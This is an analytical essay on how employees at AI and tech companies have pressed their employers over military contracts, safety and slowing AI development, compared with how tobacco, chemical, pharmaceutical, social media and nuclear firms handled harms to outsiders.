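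### Project Maven and other early campaigns

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, and many colleagues feared the military would use the technology to pick people to kill. About 4,000 employees signed a petition and several resigned, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract, then published the pledge on weapons that it kept until 2025.

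The staff won on behalf of outsiders, since the people in danger lived where the drones flew. But the contract was a fairly easy target. It was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, although managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, surveyed six years of such campaigns in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He credited their successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power, since companies wanted more AI specialists than they could find. Even so, employees often lost. Google dropped Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after about 1,400 employees objected. But Microsoft kept its contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency and the army despite letters from its staff, and Amazon went on selling facial recognition to the police until the nationwide protests of 2020. Employees won two of these five campaigns,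 both at Google. Journalists covered all five, and unreported objections probably succeeded less often.

Google's staff also acted on their own behalf. In November 2018 about 20,000 of them walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. A week later Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board dismissed him on Friday, November 17. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire him, and OpenAI's employees published a letter saying they might follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. By Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed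 him were leaving the board.

The employees who signed the letter had personal reasons to do so. Many liked Altman, all of them needed an employer, and a planned sale would soon let employees exchange their shares for cash. The letter also accused the directors of failing the company's mission, and some signers surely meant it. The board had explained so little that even an employee who cared a great deal about outsiders could not tell whether Altman's dismissal would protect those outsiders.

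Whatever their motives, the staff used their power against directors whose legal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. The same threat would presumably have worked if 700 people had wanted to stop a dangerous model.

### Project Nimbus and the right to warn

Five months later, in April 2024, a much smaller group of employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. They opposed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Police arrested nine of the protesters. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people within days, and about 50 in all by the campaigners' count.

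In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI apologized and released former employees from the promise.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up such agreements, let staff report dangers anonymously to the board and to regulators, allow open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They wanted the freedom to speak so that they could protect other people. OpenAI had already dropped its threat over shares, and California gave whistleblowers at frontier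 AI companies some legal protection in 2025, but no leading company is known to have accepted all four requests.

### Military contracts in 2026

In February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking their own companies to insist on the same limits. The signers argued that the government was trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in. The signers wanted to remove the excuse that another company would agree anyway, and a joint refusal by all three companies might have done so.

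OpenAI announced its classified contract that same week. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the decision led to dissent among the staff, a customer boycott and the resignation of at least one senior employee. This pressure probably helped push OpenAI to tighten the wording on surveillance, but the company still took the contract.

The fullest account of the campaign at Google is Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), which describes his unsuccessful attempts to get the company to stop selling to immigration agencies and then to keep it from accepting the Pentagon's terms. He thought a petition would fail because Google had already ignored a large one on immigration. He also thought that the company could easily withstand losing 100 ordinary research engineers, but that ten people it could not easily replace might get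 it to change course.

Turner concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to act. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner doubts that Dean used his influence to stop Google's own contract, though an outsider to those conversations can't know. Turner also sent a 25-page proposal, including contract language, to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. They had not acted on it by the time Google signed the contract, which managers had assured Turner would not happen.

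When news of the contract leaked in April, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against it, and about 1,000 had eventually signed. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Google has a limited view of how the Pentagon uses its models in classified settings and no clear power to veto a use.

In May, Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionize, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. According to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, they wanted Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The last demand would be the easiest for Google to grant, but it would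 protect outsiders least, because a manager could give the work to someone else.

Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, then resigned in June, followed in October by Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, both of DeepMind. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using up sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Google, which has kept the contract, replied that it reviews all government contracts against its policies and that staff can raise concerns safely.

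Dean left Google in August. Turner welcomed his departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge but acknowledges that no public statement gives the Pentagon contract as the reason.

### A letter that both companies endorsed

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition on slowing AI development, got a much warmer reception. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

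The letter asked very little of the companies. It asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development in case the world needs them, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some signers wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, Axios reported.

Nate Soares complained that the letter understated the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a statement by praising the commutes it might make possible. Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the mild wording was needed to get so many important people to sign. Both can be right. The wording attracted executives because it committed them to nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up.

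Mowshowitz reproduces a count that compares signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Employees, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The shares understate support among researchers, because the employee counts also include staff such as recruiters and salespeople. Even so, Anthropic's lead fits its claim that its mission attracts people who worry about AI.

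About 1,000 Google employees signed the letter against the Pentagon contract, which threatened strangers, but only about 200 signed one about a danger to everyone, including themselves. If people objected mainly to protect themselves, the second letter should have drawn more signatures. The two letters aren't fully comparable, since anyone at Google could feel implicated in the contract, while the second letter was aimed at people who build frontier models. But the difference is some evidence that staff do act for outsiders.

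### Coxon's resignation and the November arguments

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter and left Anthropic in early September. He had worked on training methods for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

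Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed the researcher who resigned, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are more worried. OpenAI's Pachocki had written the same week that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

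Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace a few days after Coxon resigned. The timing is weak evidence that the resignation prompted it, because Amodei gave other reasons and an essay that long was probably already under way.

By November the argument concerned specific models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the newest internal models could be sold safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first and had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark about senior employees. Perhaps the two accounts describe different people, or perhaps worried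 executives still look complacent to their staff if they keep building.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days later, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model. Worried employees may have helped bring about the delay, but Mills's article can't have caused it, because the spokesperson had already mentioned a delay of this kind to her.

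### Whom the staff were defending

The table sorts the main episodes by whose interests were at stake.

| Episode | Whom staff were defending | How many took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Outsiders | About 4,000 | Google let the contract end |
| Harassment walkout, 2018 | Themselves | About 20,000 | Google changed its rule within a week |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Their jobs, shares and chief executive | Over 700 of about 770 | Full success in five days |
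| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Outsiders | About 50 fired | Google kept the contract |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Their own right to speak, for others' sake | 13 | Partial |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Outsiders | Hundreds | OpenAI and Google both signed contracts |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Outsiders | About 1,000, plus a union vote and resignations | Google kept the contract |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Everyone | Over 1,200 | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, at no cost to them |

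Staff won both times they acted mainly for themselves. They won one of the four campaigns for outsiders in the table, or two of five counting Dragonfly, and none after 2018. With so few cases, the size of the protest could explain the results just as well as the motive. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023. About 5 percent of Google's workforce signed the Maven petition, and about half of 1 percent of a much larger workforce signed the 2026 letter.

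But the size of a protest depends partly on its motive. Nearly everyone at OpenAI stood to lose something if the company collapsed, so nearly all had a reason to sign. Concern for strangers varies from person to person, and people who feel it can disagree about how to protect them. Some of Google's engineers presumably thought a better-armed Pentagon would protect strangers.

What the staff asked for also matters. Google could give up Maven at a cost of about $15 million and change its arbitration rule for almost nothing. Agreeing to the staff's demands in 2026 would have meant defying a government that had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Concern among the staff may have been as strong in 2026 as in 2018 and still have failed because Google had more to lose by agreeing.

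### What gives staff power, and what takes it away

Staff have power when a company can't replace them. OpenAI's employees were valuable enough that Microsoft offered to hire all of them, so they could threaten to leave without risking their careers. Turner's estimate about the ten stars suggests that this power is concentrated in a few people. This makes organizing easier because a campaign needs only those few. But they are usually senior, well paid and close to the executives they would have to oppose, and the campaign fails if they prefer to argue in private.

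Several things weaken everyone else.

**Unvested shares.** Companies usually hand over shares in stages over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares had vested, so his protest cost him money. OpenAI's old agreements put even vested shares at risk.

Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a joint work stoppage, notes that people on the common H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

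Kirsch wrote that Google's staff are scared to speak about AI safety or warfare because their contracts forbid them to criticize the company in public. Liguori spoke to the BBC despite such restrictions, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Current employees also told the BBC that speaking out could damage their careers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Many people signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously even though their employers welcomed it. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*.

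**Firing.** Besides the Nimbus cases, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, accusing them of leaking information about experiments with a model design that would be harder to monitor. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, says the accusations now seem false and suspects that the company wanted to make an example of someone. OpenAI may have evidence it hasn't published, but other employees will have noticed the firings either way.

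Employees can object only to harms they know about. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company learned from that episode and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon contract because Google never clearly told them.

In 2026 Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had already accepted similar terms, so an employee who asked the company to refuse had to explain what refusing would prevent.

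Automation may matter more than any of these. If a company needs 80 of its 100 engineers for a project, 21 can block it by refusing to work on it. If AI does enough of the work that the company needs only 40, 61 would have to refuse. Staff at the frontier companies are building the tools that will weaken their own power to block projects. Layoffs elsewhere in the industry have already made other tech workers more cautious, as Laura Nolan also observed.

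### Quitting or staying

Employees who think their company is doing something dangerous disagree about whether to leave. The main argument for staying is that a worried employee who quits may be replaced by someone less worried. By staying, she can also refuse a task, warn colleagues and learn what the company is planning. The main argument for leaving is that she stops contributing to the harm and can speak more freely, though her contract may still limit what she can say.

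Resigning also makes a warning more believable because it is a sacrifice. Coxon's resignation prompted two colleagues who still worked there to confirm his claims in public, whereas a comment in an internal channel would probably not have made the news. But a person can resign only once, and afterward the company has no further reason to listen unless other employees might also resign.

Alexander argues that employees who stay should organize. American labor law already protects two or more employees from being fired for acting together about their working conditions, even if they haven't held a formal election or called themselves a union. Many safety questions are also workplace questions, including how many people work on safety, how the company treats whistleblowers, and whether AI will replace the researchers. Employees can still strike over a question with no link to the workplace,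 but the company may fire them. Alexander thinks this matters little, because top researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and no company wants to lose a dozen at once.

Alexander's best argument concerns replacement reasoning. Suppose Altman tells his researchers that they must build a design that is hard to monitor, because Anthropic will build it otherwise. Organized staff at OpenAI could ask organized staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company tried to build it. If they would, neither company can use the other as an excuse. Alexander says negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, though he admits his example may be borderline legal. An agreement between the two staffs would also not stop Meta or DeepSeek from building the design.

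Organized staff could also make a company's promises more credible by protesting when it breaks them. Alexander suggests that staff hold companies to a deadline for hiring the embedded evaluators the companies promised in September.

A union gives employees power but doesn't determine how they use it. OpenAI's staff had no union in 2023 and still forced out most of the board. At a company whose employees each own shares worth millions of dollars, a union could just as easily oppose a costly delay. The DeepMind union is more encouraging because its members organized over harm to people abroad. It is also a better test of Alexander's optimism, and so far Google has not given up the contract.

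*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a one-time stoppage instead. Researchers would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for some number of months if a required number of people at every frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, or keep coming in and work only on safety. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, and publish the signers' names only if the required numbers were reached. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to stop work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

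The condition solves part of the problem that keeps individuals from stopping alone. Suppose a stoppage would cost a researcher $200,000, and she would willingly pay that to slow the whole field by three months. If she stops alone, her colleagues cover for her and she loses the money without slowing the field. Under the pledge, she pays only if enough others stop too. But once the required number is reached, she is still tempted to keep working, though less strongly, because one person among a thousand makes little difference. Hart and Zingales's shareholder is in a similar position, since she would vote against pollution but sells her shares to the polluter anyway. Publishing the names helps, because colleagues would know who backed out.

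The proposal lists other difficulties. Nobody has found a way to check that a signer really works at a frontier company without the risk that the employer finds out. Researchers at Chinese companies might face trouble from their government as well as their employer. One commenter warned that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a stoppage would slow it less.

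The July letter gives a rough idea of how much support the pledge might get. The letter asked for no sacrifice, and on the first day it had 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. If the pledge required even 100 people from every company, Meta would probably fall short, and the staff of a single company could keep everyone else at work by not signing.

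## How other industries behaved when outsiders bore the harm

Frontier AI companies are young, and most of what their staff tell executives about danger stays private. Some older industries have longer records because lawsuits forced companies to hand over internal documents, which make it possible to compare what executives knew with what they did.

### Tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Researchers in Britain and the United States had reported in 1950 that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. In a newer experiment, mice had developed tumors after their skin was painted with cigarette tar. Earlier in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research for his employer and concluded that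 the clinical studies tended to confirm the link.

The tobacco companies replied in January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research. Read literally, this commitment was as strong as OpenAI's Charter. But for the next four decades the companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused disease.

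Tobacco companies were more candid in private than in public. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1963 that the company was selling an addictive drug, nicotine. In 1994 the heads of seven companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

That same year, thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents became public after a paralegal copied them. States were also starting to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers. Liggett, a small company, broke with the others and settled in 1996, and a year later it admitted that smoking causes cancer. It did so because it couldn't afford to keep fighting, so even this admission is poor evidence of concern for smokers. In November 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising.

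### PFOA at DuPont and 3M

DuPont's papers give an unusually clear view of a single decision. The company used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and from 1951 it released the chemical into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied thousands of internal documents that came out in court. (Luigi Zingales is also one of the two economists who described amoral drift.)

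DuPont's chief toxicologist knew by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company also knew that the chemical does not break down and that it builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers and found that two had similar defects. It moved women out of the PFOA unit but told neither the authorities nor the plant's neighbors.

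In 1984 DuPont quietly sent employees to collect local tap water, including from their own homes, and found PFOA in it. That May, nine heads of business units met with scientific and legal staff at headquarters. The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it and pay to contain it, or keep using it without containing it. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They chose the last option, and the company later more than doubled production.

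Shapira and Zingales worked out whether polluting made financial sense for DuPont. The company began paying heavily only in 2017, when it settled about 3,500 claims for $670.7 million. Money invested in 1984 would have grown about tenfold by 2017, so a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth only about $100 million in 1984. They calculate that polluting was more profitable if the executives saw less than a 19 percent chance of the company being caught and punished, which implies that containing the chemical would have cost about $19 million in 1984 money. Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales doubt it was as high as 19 percent, since it took several unlikely events to expose DuPont.

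The documents don't prove that anyone meant to hurt people. The executives were unsure how harmful small doses were. The memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a hazard, but it left out important findings. DuPont's leaders could have paid for more research and chose not to, much like the people in the experiments who declined to find out whom their choice would hurt.

DuPont was much more careful with its own workers. It set strict exposure limits for them, and executives heard assurances that the plant was meeting them. Shapira and Zingales found no similar discussion of safe levels for the community. Some workers lived in that community and drank its water, so they shared its risk, but the people who made the decision were hundreds of miles away and did not.

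3M also had troubling evidence. In 1978 it stopped a study of a chemical closely related to PFOA after 20 days because all the exposed monkeys had died, and by 1986 it was telling DuPont to burn PFOA or put it in a commercial landfill. When 3M decided around 2000 to phase PFOA out, DuPont began making the chemical itself. Anyone at 3M who had argued that quitting was pointless because someone else would make PFOA would have been right about DuPont.

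The secret came out because the Tennants, a farming family, sued DuPont when their cattle died after drinking from a creek near one of its landfills. The lawsuit uncovered the documents, and a class action by the family's neighbors led DuPont to accept an independent scientific panel. In 2012 the panel linked the pollution to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont stopped using PFOA the next year. By the time the story broke, the people who had been in charge in the 1980s had died, retired, or escaped mention in the press.

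### Opioids at Purdue

Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Its sales representatives told doctors that the pill's slow release made addiction unlikely, and often that fewer than 1 percent of patients became addicted. Federal prosecutors later concluded that the company learned within a few years that people were crushing and snorting the pills, and hid what it knew. In a 2001 email, Richard Sackler, the company's president and a member of the family that owned it, blamed the users, calling them "reckless criminals".

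In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about OxyContin and agreed to pay about $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to lesser charges, and none went to prison. Purdue kept promoting the drug to doctors until 2018. The Sackler family took more than $10 billion out of the company between 2008 and 2017, though roughly half went to taxes. Thousands of lawsuits drove Purdue into bankruptcy in 2019. In November 2025 a judge approved a settlement worth about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers.

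Hart and Zingales's account of shareholders selling to a less scrupulous buyer can't explain what Purdue did, because the Sacklers owned the whole company and no outside investor could have replaced them for being too careful. Founder control like Anthropic's likewise doesn't guarantee that the people in control will be careful. The Sacklers were also famous donors to museums and universities, but they still sold OxyContin. Their philanthropy did give the public a way to punish them, since the Louvre took down the family's name in 2019 and the Metropolitan Museum in 2021, but by then the drug had been on sale for more than 20 years.

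### Social media and minors

The most recent case is still in the courts. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked internal research, including a 2019 slide that said Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta, which owns both platforms, said the figure covered only girls who already had such issues.

In August 2026 California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial on behalf of a larger group of states, alleging that it had designed its apps to be addictive to children and hidden the risks. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies found harmful experiences were much more common among young users than the company admitted. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that reminds people to close the app. Meta had promoted it publicly,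 but according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026), an internal document showed that 1.8 percent of teenagers used it.

Meta settled in the second week of the trial, and the judge approved the deal within hours. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the company, which denies the allegations, will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a nighttime block that only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will be able to report to the attorneys general. Thousands of other cases against social media companies continue.

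The money alone would hardly discourage a company of this size. Random Lengths News' *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement in Landmark Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so its annual payments would be less than 1 percent of that. The restrictions probably matter more. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the two-hour limit drops to one hour and Meta pays more. Meta's chief legal officer said that success depended on the other platforms following. A company willing to be careful only if its rivals are too could accept a rule like this without having to trust them first.

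### How long the penalty took

| Case | Clear internal warning | What the company did next | First large penalty | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1953 | Promised to put health first and denied the link | 1998 | 45 |
| PFOA at DuPont | 1984 | More than doubled production | 2017 | 33 |
| OxyContin | Late 1990s | Kept promoting it | 2007 | About 10 |
| Instagram and minors | 2019 | Promoted a safety feature that few teenagers used | 2026 | 7 |

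The dates of the warnings are partly a matter of judgment, but the delay before a penalty clearly affects how much it deters. At the interest rate implied by Shapira and Zingales's figures, about 7 percent a year, a $1 billion penalty due in seven years is worth about $610 million today. If DuPont had expected to pay in seven years, polluting would have been more profitable only if the chance of punishment was below about 3 percent, instead of 19 percent.

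### An industry that promised to police itself

These companies are famous because they behaved badly, so they cannot show how often companies harm outsiders for profit. DuPont is slightly better evidence than the others, since Shapira and Zingales chose it as a company that should have been unlikely to do this, given its excellent reputation for environmental responsibility. But it is still only one case, and the chemical industry offers a broader test.

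In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 practices, such as reducing waste, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

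In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the program on 3,606 plants, using the emissions that American factories have had to report to the government since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and what it made, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

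Companies that were dirtier than expected for their size and products were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved no faster than other companies, and by some measures more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the program. King and Lenox add that members might have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

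It is hard to tell whether the program made companies pollute more or attracted companies that already did. Two economists later tried to separate these explanations using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They relied partly on whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the program existed, since a company could not have joined that early in order to hide behind the program. They found that membership in the program raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

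King and Lenox suggest why a promise to be careful might have this effect. When every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones. After an accident, a member can also cite the badge as evidence that it took reasonable care. A company that expects this protection has less reason to spend money on preventing accidents.

The trade association could achieve its aim by changing what people thought, without making plants cleaner. A fishing village that overfishes loses its own fish, but a chemical company that pollutes a river suffers only if people blame it. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied such programs, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the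 consequences of failure often fall on the whole industry, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others.

Responsible Care did change after researchers measured it. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the association as saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the program. He argues that effective programs depend on pressure from governments or campaigners and on impartial checks.

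Many AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the earlier version of Responsible Care, since the companies mostly set and judge their own thresholds. But the researchers could grade chemical companies only because the law required every plant to report its emissions in pounds. AI companies report no comparable figures on the harm their models do to outsiders.

### Why cheating a customer costs more than poisoning a stranger

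Even without sanctions from a trade association, a company might avoid harming people because customers and investors would punish it. Economists have measured this punishment by subtracting a company's legal costs from the fall in its share value when news of the harm breaks. If its shares lose $50 million in value and its fines and cleanup cost $50 million, investors don't expect it to lose anything more from damage to its reputation.

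Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, applied this method to 283 violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 1991. Shares fell by an average of 1.58 percent on news of an allegation and 1.92 percent on news of a lawsuit or formal charge. These losses were no larger than the legal costs, so the damage to reputation was close to zero.

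*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) also found no significant reputational penalty. It covered 478 violations up to 2000 but had the fines for only 148, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and found no significant penalty in more recent data either.

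Companies that cheat the people they do business with lose much more than companies that harm outsiders. In an earlier study of companies that defrauded customers, suppliers or other business partners, Karpoff and Lott found that lost reputation made up over 90 percent of the cost to the company. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined companies that misled investors with false accounts. Of every $100 of market value these companies lost, about $67 came from lost reputation and less than $9 from legal penalties. The rest was the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price.

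The difference comes from who can punish the company. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and harms fishermen downstream. The fishermen can't take their business elsewhere, because they were never its customers. Its customers could leave, but the dumping doesn't make their metal parts worse. By contrast, a customer who discovers that a company has cheated him has good reason to leave, and a lender who discovers false accounts will charge more for the next loan.

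The same difference applies to AI companies. If a customer used a company's software to shut down a hospital in another country, the other customers would still have a product that worked. The average loss in these studies was about 2 percent, and nearly all of it came from legal costs. Under the decision rule, it would take a 40 percent loss to stop a developer who was personally safe and indifferent to others.

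Ordinary violations are a poor guide to what would happen after a disaster that killed a million people, when the public might well boycott the company responsible. The studies also measure only share prices, and executives may mind losing the respect of their friends even when the share price recovers. Employees who care about strangers can also punish the company by leaving.

### A gift that cost little

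Companies sometimes help outsiders without being sued. In the 1970s scientists at Merck discovered ivermectin, which became a very profitable treatment for parasites in animals. One of them, William Campbell, suggested that it might work against river blindness, a disease spread by blackflies that threatened tens of millions of people, mostly in Africa. The drug worked, but the people who needed it couldn't pay for it, and Merck failed to find governments or aid agencies that would. In 1987 its chief executive, Roy Vagelos, announced that Merck would give the drug away to everyone who needed it, for as long as they needed it.

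Merck has kept that promise for almost four decades and has donated billions of treatments. The World Health Organization has verified that several countries have eliminated the disease. Good publicity and recruitment may have helped Merck, but the patients had no money and little political power, so the decision is hard to explain without some concern for them. Merck's leaders also came from medical research, and Vagelos was a physician.

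Merck did less well when concern for patients threatened a profitable product. In 2000 a trial found that patients who took its painkiller Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those who took an older drug. Merck argued that the older drug must be protecting the heart. It went on selling Vioxx, which brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, and withdrew it in 2004 after another trial confirmed the risk. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. Merck's explanation of the first trial was somewhat plausible, and it withdrew the drug voluntarily. Giving ivermectin away cost Merck little because animal sales had already paid for the research, while withdrawing Vioxx in 2000 would have meant giving up billions of dollars on uncertain evidence.

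Anthropic's charitable fund is closer to the ivermectin gift, and withholding a profitable model is closer to withdrawing Vioxx. A company's generosity with its profits is therefore weak evidence of whether it would give up a profitable product.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The American nuclear industry is the best-known success of self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, some borrowed from other companies, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. The institute reports the grades at a closed meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face everyone else. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

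Rees's title describes the companies' motive. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors. Something like this happened in 2011, when Germany responded to the Fukushima accident in Japan by closing eight of its own reactors. Under American law, if an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor have to help pay. These shared risks give companies a reason to care about each other's safety even if they aren't concerned for the people living near the plants.

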